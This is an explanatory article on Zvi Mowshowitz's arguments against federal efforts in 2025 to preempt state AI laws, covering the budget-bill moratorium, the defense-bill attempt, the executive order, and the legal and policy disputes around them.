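# Zvi Mowshowitz on the push to preempt state AI laws, November–December 2025

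## What was the fight over state AI laws, and where did Mowshowitz stand before it?

In November and December 2025, the Trump administration and House Republican leaders tried to stop American states from regulating artificial intelligence. They first tried to put a ban in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. When that failed, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at the same state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, argued against both moves in his weekly posts as they happened. He had already set out his main objection that summer, when a similar ban nearly passed as part of a budget bill.

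### How preemption works

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". In *Federal Preemption*, a primer written for Congress, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) distinguish two forms, both of which depend on what Congress intended. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. In implied preemption, a court infers from a statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law. The court may find that federal rules already fill the field, as they do in nuclear safety, or that the two laws conflict, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

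In this debate, a "moratorium" meant a ban, for a set number of years, on states making or enforcing AI laws. Preemption usually replaces state rules with federal ones, but a moratorium need not. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* classed the version in the 2025 budget bill as express preemption. The argument was over whether Congress should pass a moratorium, and few people doubted that it could.

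A president acting alone has much less power over state laws than Congress does. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) explains that an executive order announces policy and instructs federal officials, but generally cannot cancel a state statute. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulation, but generally only where Congress has authorized it. That leaves a president with indirect means, such as ordering lawsuits against the states or putting their federal grants at risk. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made the same point about executive orders in a post that Government Technology quoted: "An executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action."

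### The state laws

Three state measures dominated the argument. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, applies to developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) lists its main provisions. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they have incorporated national and international standards and industry best practices. The law creates a channel for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the state Attorney General seek civil penalties for noncompliance. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, calls the law light-touch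 because every frontier developer already writes and publishes safety protocols of the kind it requires.

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, instead covered "high-risk" systems that make consequential decisions about people in areas such as housing, employment and health care. Developers of these systems and businesses using them would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Loeb & Loeb's *Colorado Presses Pause on Its AI Act* (2025) lists risk management programs, impact assessments and disclosure to consumers among the key requirements. The state's politicians soon had doubts, and in August 2025 they postponed the start date to June 30, 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What's Ahead* (2025) reported.

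New York's RAISE Act resembled California's SB 53. The version lawmakers passed on June 12, 2025 would have required large developers to adopt safety and security protocols before releasing a model, review them every year and disclose safety incidents, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The bill did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025). She signed it on December 19, after negotiating changes that, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, brought it closer to SB 53.

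None of the three was in force when the fight began in November. SB 53 was due to take effect on January 1, 2026. Both sides were arguing about burdens and benefits that nobody had yet observed.

### The patchwork argument and the states' answer

Supporters of preemption complained of a "patchwork" of differing state laws that a company must obey at once. They argued that uniform rules would cut compliance costs for businesses that operate across state lines and leave more room for innovation. The R Street Institute counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills introduced in the United States in the first five months of 2025, mostly in the states. *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, a letter from July 2025, added that the patchwork would keep changing and hamper innovation while delivering lesser benefits.

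Colorado was this side's strongest example. Bullock reports that Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had signed the state's AI act, was willing to support broad preemption to get rid of it. But Colorado later fixed the law without federal preemption, which helps the other side. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) records that Polis signed a lighter replacement in May 2026 and that the original act never took effect.

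The states answered that somebody had to act. Newsom's office justified SB 53 by citing the federal government's failure to enact comprehensive AI policy, and offered the law as a model for the country. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, likewise pointed to a Congress that seemed unable to legislate while AI companies' demands for energy and data put pressure on households and creators. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, conceded that the patchwork was a problem but objected that a moratorium would halt the state experiments from which better policy comes. Adkins and colleagues note that preemption disputes commonly set experimentation against uniformity. This dispute was unusual because, at least in the summer of 2025, the proposal for uniformity included no rule to replace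 the state laws.

### The budget bill moratorium

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said he suggested a moratorium on state AI laws in a 2024 paper, drawing on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred state and local taxes on internet transactions. According to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, the language first appeared on a Sunday night in May 2025, when a House committee added it to a plan to upgrade the Commerce Department's computer systems, part of Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The House approved this version the same month.

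Republicans were moving the package through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. Everything in a reconciliation bill must concern the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, needed to attach the moratorium to funding. The committee's text, which Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* dates to June 5, tied the ten-year pause to $500 million in new funds for the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) grant program. Bullock explains that under the final drafts, only states that accepted a share of the new money would have risked their broadband funding.

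The measure was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. But Republican opposition put it at risk. On June 29 Cruz reached a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that cut the pause to five years and tried to exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's rights in their own name, voice and likeness. Arnold and Bullock read the new text that evening and concluded in *The AI Moratorium* (2025) that it seemed not to protect those laws.

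Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. On July 1, near the end of a 27-hour voting session, the Senate adopted the amendment 99–1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no. The rest of the package passed 51–50 on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, and Trump signed it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

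### Where Mowshowitz stood

Mowshowitz publishes a long, numbered post on AI every week. It sorts the news under dozens of headings, with regulation usually under "The Quest for Sane Regulations". A typical entry quotes someone, often at length and with the speaker's name first, and then gives Mowshowitz's reply. A hasty reader can easily attribute the quoted words to him.

Mowshowitz's main concern, which shapes the sort of regulation he wants, is that AI systems more capable than humans could end in catastrophe, even human extinction. In *AI #123*, his weekly post from the days after the Senate vote, he put the chance of a "supremely bad" outcome above 50%. He had supported SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and he warned in the same post that those who passed it up would not get a better debate later, especially after a major disaster.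 He is generally skeptical of regulation, and he also offered in the post to support anyone who wanted to abolish occupational licensing for accountants and lawyers.

He also checked the patchwork complaint against the numbers. *AI #123* quotes an analysis of the "1,000+" state bills by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. Adler found that roughly 40% of them were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest imposed no specific requirements on AI developers. He guessed that at most 40 or so proposals a year mattered for frontier development, and noted that about 80% of state bills never become law. Mowshowitz calculated that this leaves eight meaningful laws a year, though he added that "even one bill can be a big something". The figure covers frontier development, which he cares about most. A company using AI to screen job applicants would also have to count laws like Colorado's.

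Mowshowitz argued against the moratorium in a separate post, *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (July 1, 2025). He thought Blackburn was worried about the wrong dangers, including child safety, but he agreed with her that if Congress would not regulate AI, it should not stop others from doing so. He also disputed the claim that Congress must block states before they pass something foolish. The moratorium would have suspended existing state laws, he pointed out, so Congress had the power to undo such laws after they passed. It could wait and override state laws only once they looked likely to do real harm, or preempt one subject at a time as it got federal replacements ready. He was therefore not opposed to preemption as such. The weakness of this argument is that a Congress too gridlocked to write AI rules may also be too gridlocked to remove bad state ones, and companies would bear the cost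 in the meantime.

Mowshowitz took little cheer from the victory. He wrote that the opposition that mattered came from Republicans, including some very close to Trump's movement, who feared big technology companies and cared about privacy, children, copyright and bias against conservatives. Hardly anyone had openly mentioned catastrophic risk, and neither side had offered a plan for governing advanced AI over the long term.

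Mowshowitz also did not take the 99–1 result at face value. He first thought that senators had abandoned a losing cause once they had political cover. Then he read Neil Chilson, a commentator with whom he often disagrees, who said that Republican leaders had arranged the lopsided vote to reunite their party before the final vote on the bill. According to Chilson, they had wanted 100–0, but Tillis's vote prevented it. In *AI #123*, Mowshowitz settled on a version that combined the two accounts, which he credited to Daniel Eth. In this version, there was a real preference cascade, in which people voice doubts they had kept private once enough others do the same. It began when the votes against the moratorium passed 50, and Republican leaders then pushed for unanimity to disguise it.

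The vote count is consistent with this explanation. Republicans held 53 seats, and a reporter whom Mowshowitz quoted on July 1 had counted three likely Republican defectors. With all 47 Democrats, that made 50 votes, one short of a majority, so one more defection would have decided the vote. The explanation rests on accounts from people close to the fight, because no roll call can show how senators would have voted without the leadership's signal. If the explanation is right, the 99–1 tally greatly overstates how firmly the Senate opposed a moratorium. Mowshowitz wrote that the measure "came dangerously close to passing", and he expected its backers to try again.

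### Timeline, November 17 to December 11, 2025

- **November 17:** House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tells Punchbowl News that he is looking at putting preemption into the NDAA, according to Transformer's *Preemption isn't looking any better second time round*.
- **November 18:** Trump endorses the idea and calls for a single "Federal Standard".
- **November 19:** Transformer publishes a leaked draft executive order directed at state AI laws. (DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) dates the leak to November 20.)
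- **November 20:** House Republican leaders reportedly ask the White House to hold the order back while they negotiate in Congress.
- **Early December:** The attempt to put preemption into the defense bill fails.
- **December 11:** Trump signs the executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".

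## What did he say about the leaked draft order?

Mowshowitz thought the leaked draft order was hostile and rested on bad law. He accepted that the administration could sue states over their AI laws, because a court would then decide who was right, but not that it could withhold broadband money from states whose laws no court had struck down. He wrote this on November 20, 2025, in *AI #143*, where he went through the draft section by section, usually in a few sentences each.

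The LessWrong post *Rumored Trump EO* reproduces the draft's text, which its author copied from the PDF using ChatGPT and checked only quickly. In section 1, the drafters argued that American companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win a race with the country's adversaries. They described California's SB 53, without naming it, as a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. Colorado's act, they wrote, might "force AI models to embed DEI in their programming" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and to produce false results. Mowshowitz called the Colorado law "quite terrible" but thought this description of it was unfair. He also thought the drafters' claim about 1,000 state AI bills was severely overstated.

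### Lawsuits against the states

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, was preempted by existing federal regulations, or was otherwise unlawful. Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of "onerous" state laws, including at least those that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

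Mowshowitz expected the administration "to find out this is not how the constitution works". He considered these sections "rather hostile acts", nastily and disingenuously written, but concluded that "it's the courts, it's fair play". He also saw some good in the lawsuits, since rulings would bring clarity.

He associated two of the legal theories with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Under the first, AI models are speech, so the First Amendment protects everything to do with AI. He called this "frankly, nonsense" and wished "good luck" to anyone arguing that a duty to disclose safety protocols raises a serious First Amendment concern.

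He was rejecting the theory's most extreme version. A month earlier, in *AI #138 Part 2*, he had written that he was inclined to think restrictions on AI speech violate the rights of users or developers, with exceptions for grave dangers. On that view, a law dictating what a chatbot may tell people could violate the First Amendment even if SB 53 does not. The disclosure question is also closer than his "good luck" suggests. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), a16z's own statement of its case, cites recent rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that comparable disclosure laws for social media violated the First Amendment. Bullock's analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, the best check on Mowshowitz's legal conclusions, did not address the free-speech theory.

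The second theory relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even when Congress has passed no law. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that few state AI proposals openly discriminate against outsiders. But they argue that some impose burdens "clearly excessive" in relation to their local benefits, a test from the 1970 Supreme Court case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, and that some control conduct wholly outside the state.

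The main obstacle for Perault and Ramaswamy is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, in which the Supreme Court in 2023 upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. Pork farmers could adapt all their operations, keep a separate line for California or leave the state's market. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that many AI developers don't have these options. Someone who releases an open-source model cannot control who deploys it in New York, and so could face liability under the RAISE Act without doing business there. They also argue that compliance costs fall hardest on startups, and they note that six of the nine justices in *Ross* wanted to keep the *Pike* test.

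The point about startups is a weak objection to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which put their main duties on large developers, but a stronger one to broader measures such as Colorado's. Mowshowitz overstated a16z's position when he described it as a theory that "all of these laws should fall", because Perault and Ramaswamy accept that states may regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, including fraud and discrimination.

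Bullock agreed with Mowshowitz about the result, calling the commerce argument "legally meritless" as applied to the laws mentioned in the draft. On his reading of *Ross*, a state law generally survives unless it purposely favors local businesses over outsiders. *Pike* would not help challengers much either. The rule struck down in that case required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, to benefit the state's own growers, and the Court took care to distinguish it from safety legislation. To defeat the RAISE Act under *Pike*, a challenger would have to persuade a judge that its safety benefits are too small. New York's legislature had already made the opposite judgment, and Bullock doubted that a federal court would overrule it. In a later post, *The Evidence Gap*, a16z itself called for reforms to give judges better evidence and tools for weighing costs against benefits.

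But Bullock was more open to the possibility of a federal win than Mowshowitz was. He had not read every state bill, and he thought it "entirely possible" that the Task Force would get one or more laws struck down. A law that burdened outside developers and exempted local ones would be an easy target. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* is more optimistic about such challenges and predicts that many state AI measures will violate constitutional principles.

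David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, offered a simpler version of the commerce argument in a December post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025). When developers build a model in one state, train it in another and run it in a third, he wrote, "that is clearly interstate commerce". That is a good argument that Congress may regulate AI, but it does not show that states must stay out until Congress acts, which a dormant Commerce Clause challenge has to establish. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whose essay Mowshowitz reprinted and endorsed in *AI #143*, warned against stretching the clause. If any state law that fragments a market counts as a burden on commerce, he argued, then almost everything does, including occupational licenses that are not valid in other states.

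### The threat to broadband money

Section 5, which Mowshowitz called "different," concerned BEAD, the $42.45 billion federal broadband program. The Commerce Department would have declared states with laws on the section 4 list ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, the part of their grants they planned to spend on things other than building networks. Bullock reports an estimate that these funds total more than $21 billion. The draft also required the department to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatened broadband deployment, a connection Mowshowitz mocked as a pretext.

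Mowshowitz objected that the administration, rather than a court, would decide whether a state law was unconstitutional. "If you think the law is unconstitutional," he wrote, "you don't withhold duly allocated federal funding from the state." He thought the administration should go to court instead. The draft's text gives him a stronger case than the one he made. Under section 4, officials could list a law merely because it conflicted with the policy of minimal regulation in section 1. A state could therefore lose funding over a law that nobody thought unconstitutional, and it would have no chance to defend that law in court because the administration would have no grounds to sue.

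Bullock wrote that he did not know whether the courts would have stopped this. The closest precedent was the Transportation Department's attempt to make states help with immigration enforcement as a condition of its grants. In early November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled those conditions unlawful because the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. Bullock found all three arguments at least somewhat plausible for BEAD as well. Congress had considered tying BEAD money to state AI laws that summer, but an agency might not be allowed to add such a condition on its own, even if Congress could lawfully impose it. He also saw differences between the cases that could help either side, and declined to estimate the odds after one day's work.

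He nevertheless thought section 5 had more potential to affect state AI legislation than anything else in the draft. Mowshowitz distinguished between suing states and withholding money from them. A threat to funding can work without persuading a judge, because losing money for years while a case went through the courts could discourage a state even if it expected to win. The pressure would be greatest on small conservative states with large rural populations, while California and New York could afford to keep enforcing their laws.

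The federal government had allocated BEAD money to each state in 2023, but in June 2025 the agency in charge withdrew its approval for all non-deployment spending. That weakens both the threat and his phrase "duly allocated". According to Fierce Network's *Trump Executive Order could tie BEAD non-deployment funds to AI regulations*, states were widely expected to lose those funds anyway. A state that had already given up on the money had less reason to repeal a law to keep it.

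Mowshowitz did not comment on the second half of section 5, which may have mattered more. It directed every federal agency to consider making its discretionary grants conditional on states' AI laws. A state that already had such a law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it in any year it received the money. Bullock puts federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. Bullock expected the legality of these conditions to vary from grant to grant, since some grants are more closely connected to AI policy than others.

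### Preemption by agency

The next two sections gave federal agencies a role in overriding state law. Under section 6, Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chairman Brendan Carr would consult Sacks and open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that "preempts conflicting State laws". Mowshowitz called this section "actually helpful" but was otherwise scornful. He wrote that the FCC was "not who you call if you want a meaningful disclosure rule" and that preemption requires a law. He suspected that officials wanted to find the weakest rule that would let them claim to have preempted the states.

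An agency can preempt state laws without a new act of Congress if an existing law gives it that power, but Bullock could find no such authority for the FCC. The FCC had never claimed significant power over AI development. The Communications Act would let it protect telecommunications and information services from state rules, but precedent puts AI systems in neither category. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whom Bullock cites, thought the FCC was highly unlikely to succeed. Bullock did suggest a more innocent reading of section 6, in which the FCC and Sacks would only propose a standard for Congress to enact.

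Section 7 required the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement on deceptive business practices, which the FTC Act prohibits. The theory was that a state law forces developers to deceive customers if it requires them to change a model's truthful outputs, so the federal ban on deception overrides it. The likely target was Colorado. According to MeriTalk, Sacks had argued on the *All-In* podcast that developers could comply with Colorado's law only by building "a new DEI layer" into their models to prevent outputs that might have a disparate impact on protected groups.

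Mowshowitz mostly replied "Wow that theory is wild," with little argument to support his reaction. Bullock, who was more careful, believed the theory was new and noted that a policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, though companies could cite it in court. He said he didn't know whether judges would accept the theory, because he was not an expert on the FTC Act. He also said it was unclear who else could challenge the FTC if Colorado's attorney general chose not to defend a law that the state's governor disliked.

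The draft relied on courts, grants and agencies, each of which has to be judged separately. As Bullock pointed out, it did not claim that Trump could cancel state laws by himself.

Under Section 8, Sacks and the White House's director of legislative affairs would draft a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework that preempted conflicting state laws. "Okay, sure, great," Mowshowitz wrote. He wanted a framework, but he wanted it to come with preemption, not at some unspecified time afterward.

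### The dispute with David Sacks

In section 1, the drafters blamed state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. On October 14, in response to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, Sacks had written that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". The draft did not name Anthropic, but its wording is so similar that Mowshowitz was very likely right to say that the drafters had taken up Sacks's accusation.

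Mowshowitz called the accusation a lie meant to turn a bipartisan issue into a partisan one. He had made the full case in *AI #138 Part 2*, where he wrote that Anthropic did not originate the state bills. It had demanded a weaker SB 1047 and even then did not endorse it, and SB 53 was the only state bill he could remember it endorsing outright. Clark's essay had called for talking to the public about AI and listening to its concerns. Mowshowitz could not see how Sacks, given his position, could be unaware that the accusation was untrue.

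This evidence counts heavily against "principally responsible", but it does not establish what Sacks believed. Anthropic did support SB 53 and lobby against the summer moratorium, and Hammond mentions that it provided technical analysis on SB 53. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture* gives Clark's explanation that a single federal standard would be better but the federal government rarely moves quickly on large policy packages.

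Mowshowitz also found it telling that the draft attacked SB 53, since Sacks had said the law "would be acceptable as a federal framework". MeriTalk's account of the podcast supports this only in part. It reports Sacks saying that SB 53 was not bad by itself, but does not record him endorsing the law as a national framework. He objected to having many such laws at once, each with its own reports and deadlines. He said the European Union had at least tried to settle on one authority, whereas "We're gonna have 50." He repeated the point in December in an interview covered by Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025), saying that small companies would struggle with "50 different states running in 50 different directions".

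Sacks could consistently accept SB 53 as a single national rule and oppose it as one of 50 state laws. The draft is harder to reconcile with his comments because it attacks the content of SB 53 as well as the number of state laws. If a disclosure law is burdensome and based on speculation, making it national would not fix those problems.

### A threat to force a deal, or a declaration of war?

In *AI #143*, Mowshowitz quoted at length a more charitable reading by Anton Leicht, who had repeatedly argued that both sides would gain from a deal on preemption. Leicht argued that preemption's opponents had reason to wait, because they could pass state laws and hope for better politics in the next Congress. Even a decent offer might only convince them that a better one would come in a year. An order that put state laws at risk would make waiting more dangerous and give them a reason to negotiate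 now, even if its legal basis was weak. Leicht thought the administration was in a hurry because public opinion was turning against AI and this was its last chance.

Leicht himself found this reading "harder to sustain" over time. A threat produces a deal only if it comes with an offer, and he saw almost no public sign of concessions. He suggested that the defense bill could include some, perhaps rules on transparency and child safety. He thought that if the order was the whole plan, it would embolden opponents and suggest that the administration doubted its hold on Congress.

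Mowshowitz thought Leicht had made the best case he could for the administration and had still confirmed that the order was what it appeared to be. He called it "a declaration of war" because officials would claim preemption first, on a dubious legal basis, and "maybe do something about a framework at some point in the future". The people behind the draft, he wrote, "never wanted a win-win deal". He offered no direct evidence of their intentions, but the text fits his interpretation better than Leicht's. The draft sets deadlines for the lawsuits, the funding conditions and the agency actions, but none for the legislative proposal, and it does not commit the administration to any particular protection in return for preemption.

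His predictions followed from this reading:

- The attempt would fail "as a matter of law". He did not give separate odds for the lawsuits, the funding conditions and the agency actions.
- It would poison the well for any deal that both sides could accept.
- The hostile rhetoric, with no positive offer attached, would harden positions and polarize the issue further.
- AI regulation would become a salient political issue sooner.
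- The administration risked a backlash. He described this as a danger and did not say that it was certain to happen.

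## Why did he oppose preemption in the defense bill, and how did that attempt end?

Mowshowitz opposed preemption in the defense bill because its backers offered no federal rules in exchange, and because he distrusted leaving AI regulation to Washington alone. He wanted a federal framework and would have accepted some preemption to get one. In *AI #143* he wrote that he could see a case for a moratorium of two or three years if it came with strong transparency rules and a willingness to act when the disclosures revealed a problem. He reasoned that the executive branch would mostly have to handle any emergency in so short a period anyway. He called a ten-year moratorium "a very different beast" and could not see it being acceptable.

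### What a deal might have contained

Mowshowitz took his example of a reasonable deal from Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration and writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. Ball suggested rules to protect children who use AI, and transparency from the largest companies about the national security risks of their most powerful models. In return, Congress would preempt enough state law to prevent a patchwork of state rules, but would not preempt laws that aren't specific to AI, such as those on zoning, liability and crime.

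Ball had also drafted a bill, which he presented in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce the risks of frontier models. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a "model specification", a document describing how they intend the model to behave, with an annex on any changes they make for children. For three years, states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on four subjects: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The ban would then expire, but the transparency rules would remain. The bill was weaker on child safety than Ball's outline, because developers would have to describe their protections for children but not provide any.

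Mowshowitz read the bill around Thanksgiving and called it serious and narrowly tailored, though he had concerns about several passages. He knew of no other concrete proposal from anyone, including the White House.

Even a careful bill would have left some uncertainty about which state laws survived. Ball's draft spared laws "of general applicability", meaning those that apply to AI as they would to any other technology. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) warned that nobody would know exactly what that phrase covered until courts had ruled on a variety of state laws, which would probably take years. A three-year ban might expire before those rulings came.

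### Why he distrusted a deal

Mowshowitz argued that even if Congress enacted federal rules in exchange for a moratorium, the moratorium would move all the leverage to the federal government, mostly to the executive branch. Officials could then ignore the rules or enforce them selectively to pressure particular companies. He found selective enforcement far scarier at the federal level than at the state level. If the rules proved inadequate, Congress would find it very hard to expand them to subjects such as liability and professional licensing or update them to keep up with frontier AI.

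He therefore insisted that the federal rules work without further legislation, even if the officials in charge did not want to enforce them. Republicans and AI companies would also have to be willing to let a future President Newsom or Ocasio-Cortez administer them. And the rules would have to be safe under the current administration, which he described as known for using its leverage, including to extract "golden shares", stakes that give a government special powers over a company.

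A disclosure law like Ball's would partly meet this standard. It would not tell developers how to build their models, so officials would have less to threaten them with. Neglect is harder to guard against, because a state that had lost its own law could do little if nobody enforced the federal one. Congress could reduce that risk by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, as it did in the 1998 law on children's online privacy. An expiry date would also help, since states would regain their powers without another vote in Congress, and this is a good reason to treat three years and ten years as different proposals.

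Mowshowitz doubted that the other side wanted such a bargain. He wrote that AI companies wanted preemption and that, unless they were forced to offer more, their offer of a federal framework was "nothing, or damn close to nothing". He invited them to prove him wrong by publishing a proposal.

### "Muddle through"

Mowshowitz did not think the danger of an onerous patchwork of state laws justified acting early. He wrote that the American system is designed to "muddle through" exactly this type of problem, because Congress could still preempt state laws once they caused trouble. He had made the same point about Congress in July. The power to preempt might have some effect even if Congress did not use it, since a threat "can be stronger than its execution".

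He acknowledged that he was borrowing his opponents' reasoning. Ball and others argue against regulating AI too early because government can respond once it sees actual harms. Mowshowitz thought this worked for state laws, which Congress can override, but not for sufficiently advanced AI, because people who create minds more capable than their own may not get a chance to observe the results and correct the mistake. He complained that some of his opponents worried about losing control this way to state regulators but not to AI systems.

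In arguing against a deal, he expects Congress to struggle to update federal rules. That is in tension with his argument for waiting, which relies on Congress acting once state laws cause trouble.

The best defense is that these tasks would have different supporters. AI companies would probably oppose an attempt by Congress to tighten safety rules, but they, the White House and House leaders already wanted to remove state laws. Visible damage from a state law could also win over Democrats, as Colorado's act had won over Governor Polis. But preemption had all those backers in 2025 and still failed twice. Mowshowitz could answer that it failed because the damage was hypothetical and the backers offered nothing in return.

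In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Washington Legal Foundation's blog (WLF, 2026) described it as the latest attempt at federal preemption. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt yet to design a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it as written and wanted narrower preemption. Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, expected Washington's dysfunction to stop the bill even if the deal was worth making. If a bipartisan bill with real federal rules has such poor prospects, a company harmed by a state law cannot count on Congress to preempt that law soon.

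In *Be It Enacted*, Ball argued for acting early because he expected the number and variety of state laws to distract developers and limit the technology, even if the laws did not contradict each other. He conceded that the country could "muddle through" with state policymaking, but he thought that whether the resulting limits were wise would be "a spin of the roulette wheel". He also admitted that supporters of preemption will find it hard to know what to preempt before deciding what federal policy should be.

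By January 2026 Ball thought a true patchwork of state laws was possible and "perhaps even likely", as he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026). A New York bill would have required developers of generative AI to list the web address of every source of their training data. A Tennessee bill would have made it a felony to train a model that could form an emotional relationship with a user. Ball noted that when states settle on a few competing frameworks, the strictest usually becomes the national standard, as happened with data privacy. A single state could therefore set policy for the country while Congress waited. He concluded that Congress could not preempt such laws "piece-by-piece" and would have to do it broadly.

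This is a strong reply to Mowshowitz's idea of dealing with each problem as it arises. It is a weaker argument against waiting in general, because Congress could still pass broad preemption later, once it knew which laws did harm. Ball was also describing state bills, most of which never become law.

Mowshowitz's point about irreversible mistakes applies more narrowly than he suggested. It supports letting states regulate the most advanced models, if their laws would reduce the danger, but it gives no reason to protect state laws on pricing software or therapy chatbots. Congress could preempt much of what Ball complained about without making a catastrophe more likely.

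### Hammond's essay and the "1,000 bills"

In the essay that Mowshowitz reprinted, Samuel Hammond drew a similar line between frontier rules and everything else. Hammond wanted mainly federal rules for frontier transparency and oversight, critical safety testing, and research sharing between labs. He thought that if Congress created such a framework, it could fairly preempt state laws that did similar things, but it should not stop states from legislating "in completely different contexts". He still wanted to preempt state laws on algorithmic discrimination, which he considered redundant with civil rights law. By endorsing the essay, Mowshowitz accepted that a good federal law could replace SB 53, the kind of state law he cared about most.

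Until such a framework existed, Hammond saw little to preempt. He thought older laws that never mention AI held it back far more than transparency reports from frontier labs did. Those laws were written for a world without AI, and many are implicitly incompatible with new products and business models. The most significant state obstacles were probably rules on building data centers and supplying them with energy. Companies in almost every industry adapt their products to different states, and he did not think it absurd to ask the same of AI companies worth billions. If more states passed broad AI laws, Congress could at least learn from several approaches when it wrote a national standard.

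Supporters of preemption had often cited a figure of 1,000 state AI bills, which Hammond called "highly misleading" because legislators constantly introduce bills that then die. An article in Lawfare warned that if a few states copied New York's RAISE Act, labs would have to hire different auditors to apply different standards in each, and added that the act was only one bill out of 1,000. Ball noted in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* that the version New York's legislature passed had no audit requirement. He supported preemption, yet in that August 2025 post he counted only "several dozen" bills that would regulate AI in substance. Steven Adler, whose estimate Mowshowitz had used in the summer, reasonably asked in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* that critics who think state laws would contradict each other identify the contradictions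 instead of citing the number of proposals.

Even a small number of laws can include harmful ones. Ball was much more alarmed by new mental health laws in Illinois and Nevada than by SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which he praised for their technical realism and restraint. The Illinois law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, which it defines to include services designed to "improve" someone's mental health. Ball could not see how a chatbot company could comply when a user says they feel lonely and asks for help with their mood. Hammond was willing to call the Illinois ban counterproductive, but thought such laws would do little to slow AI because it has so many other uses.

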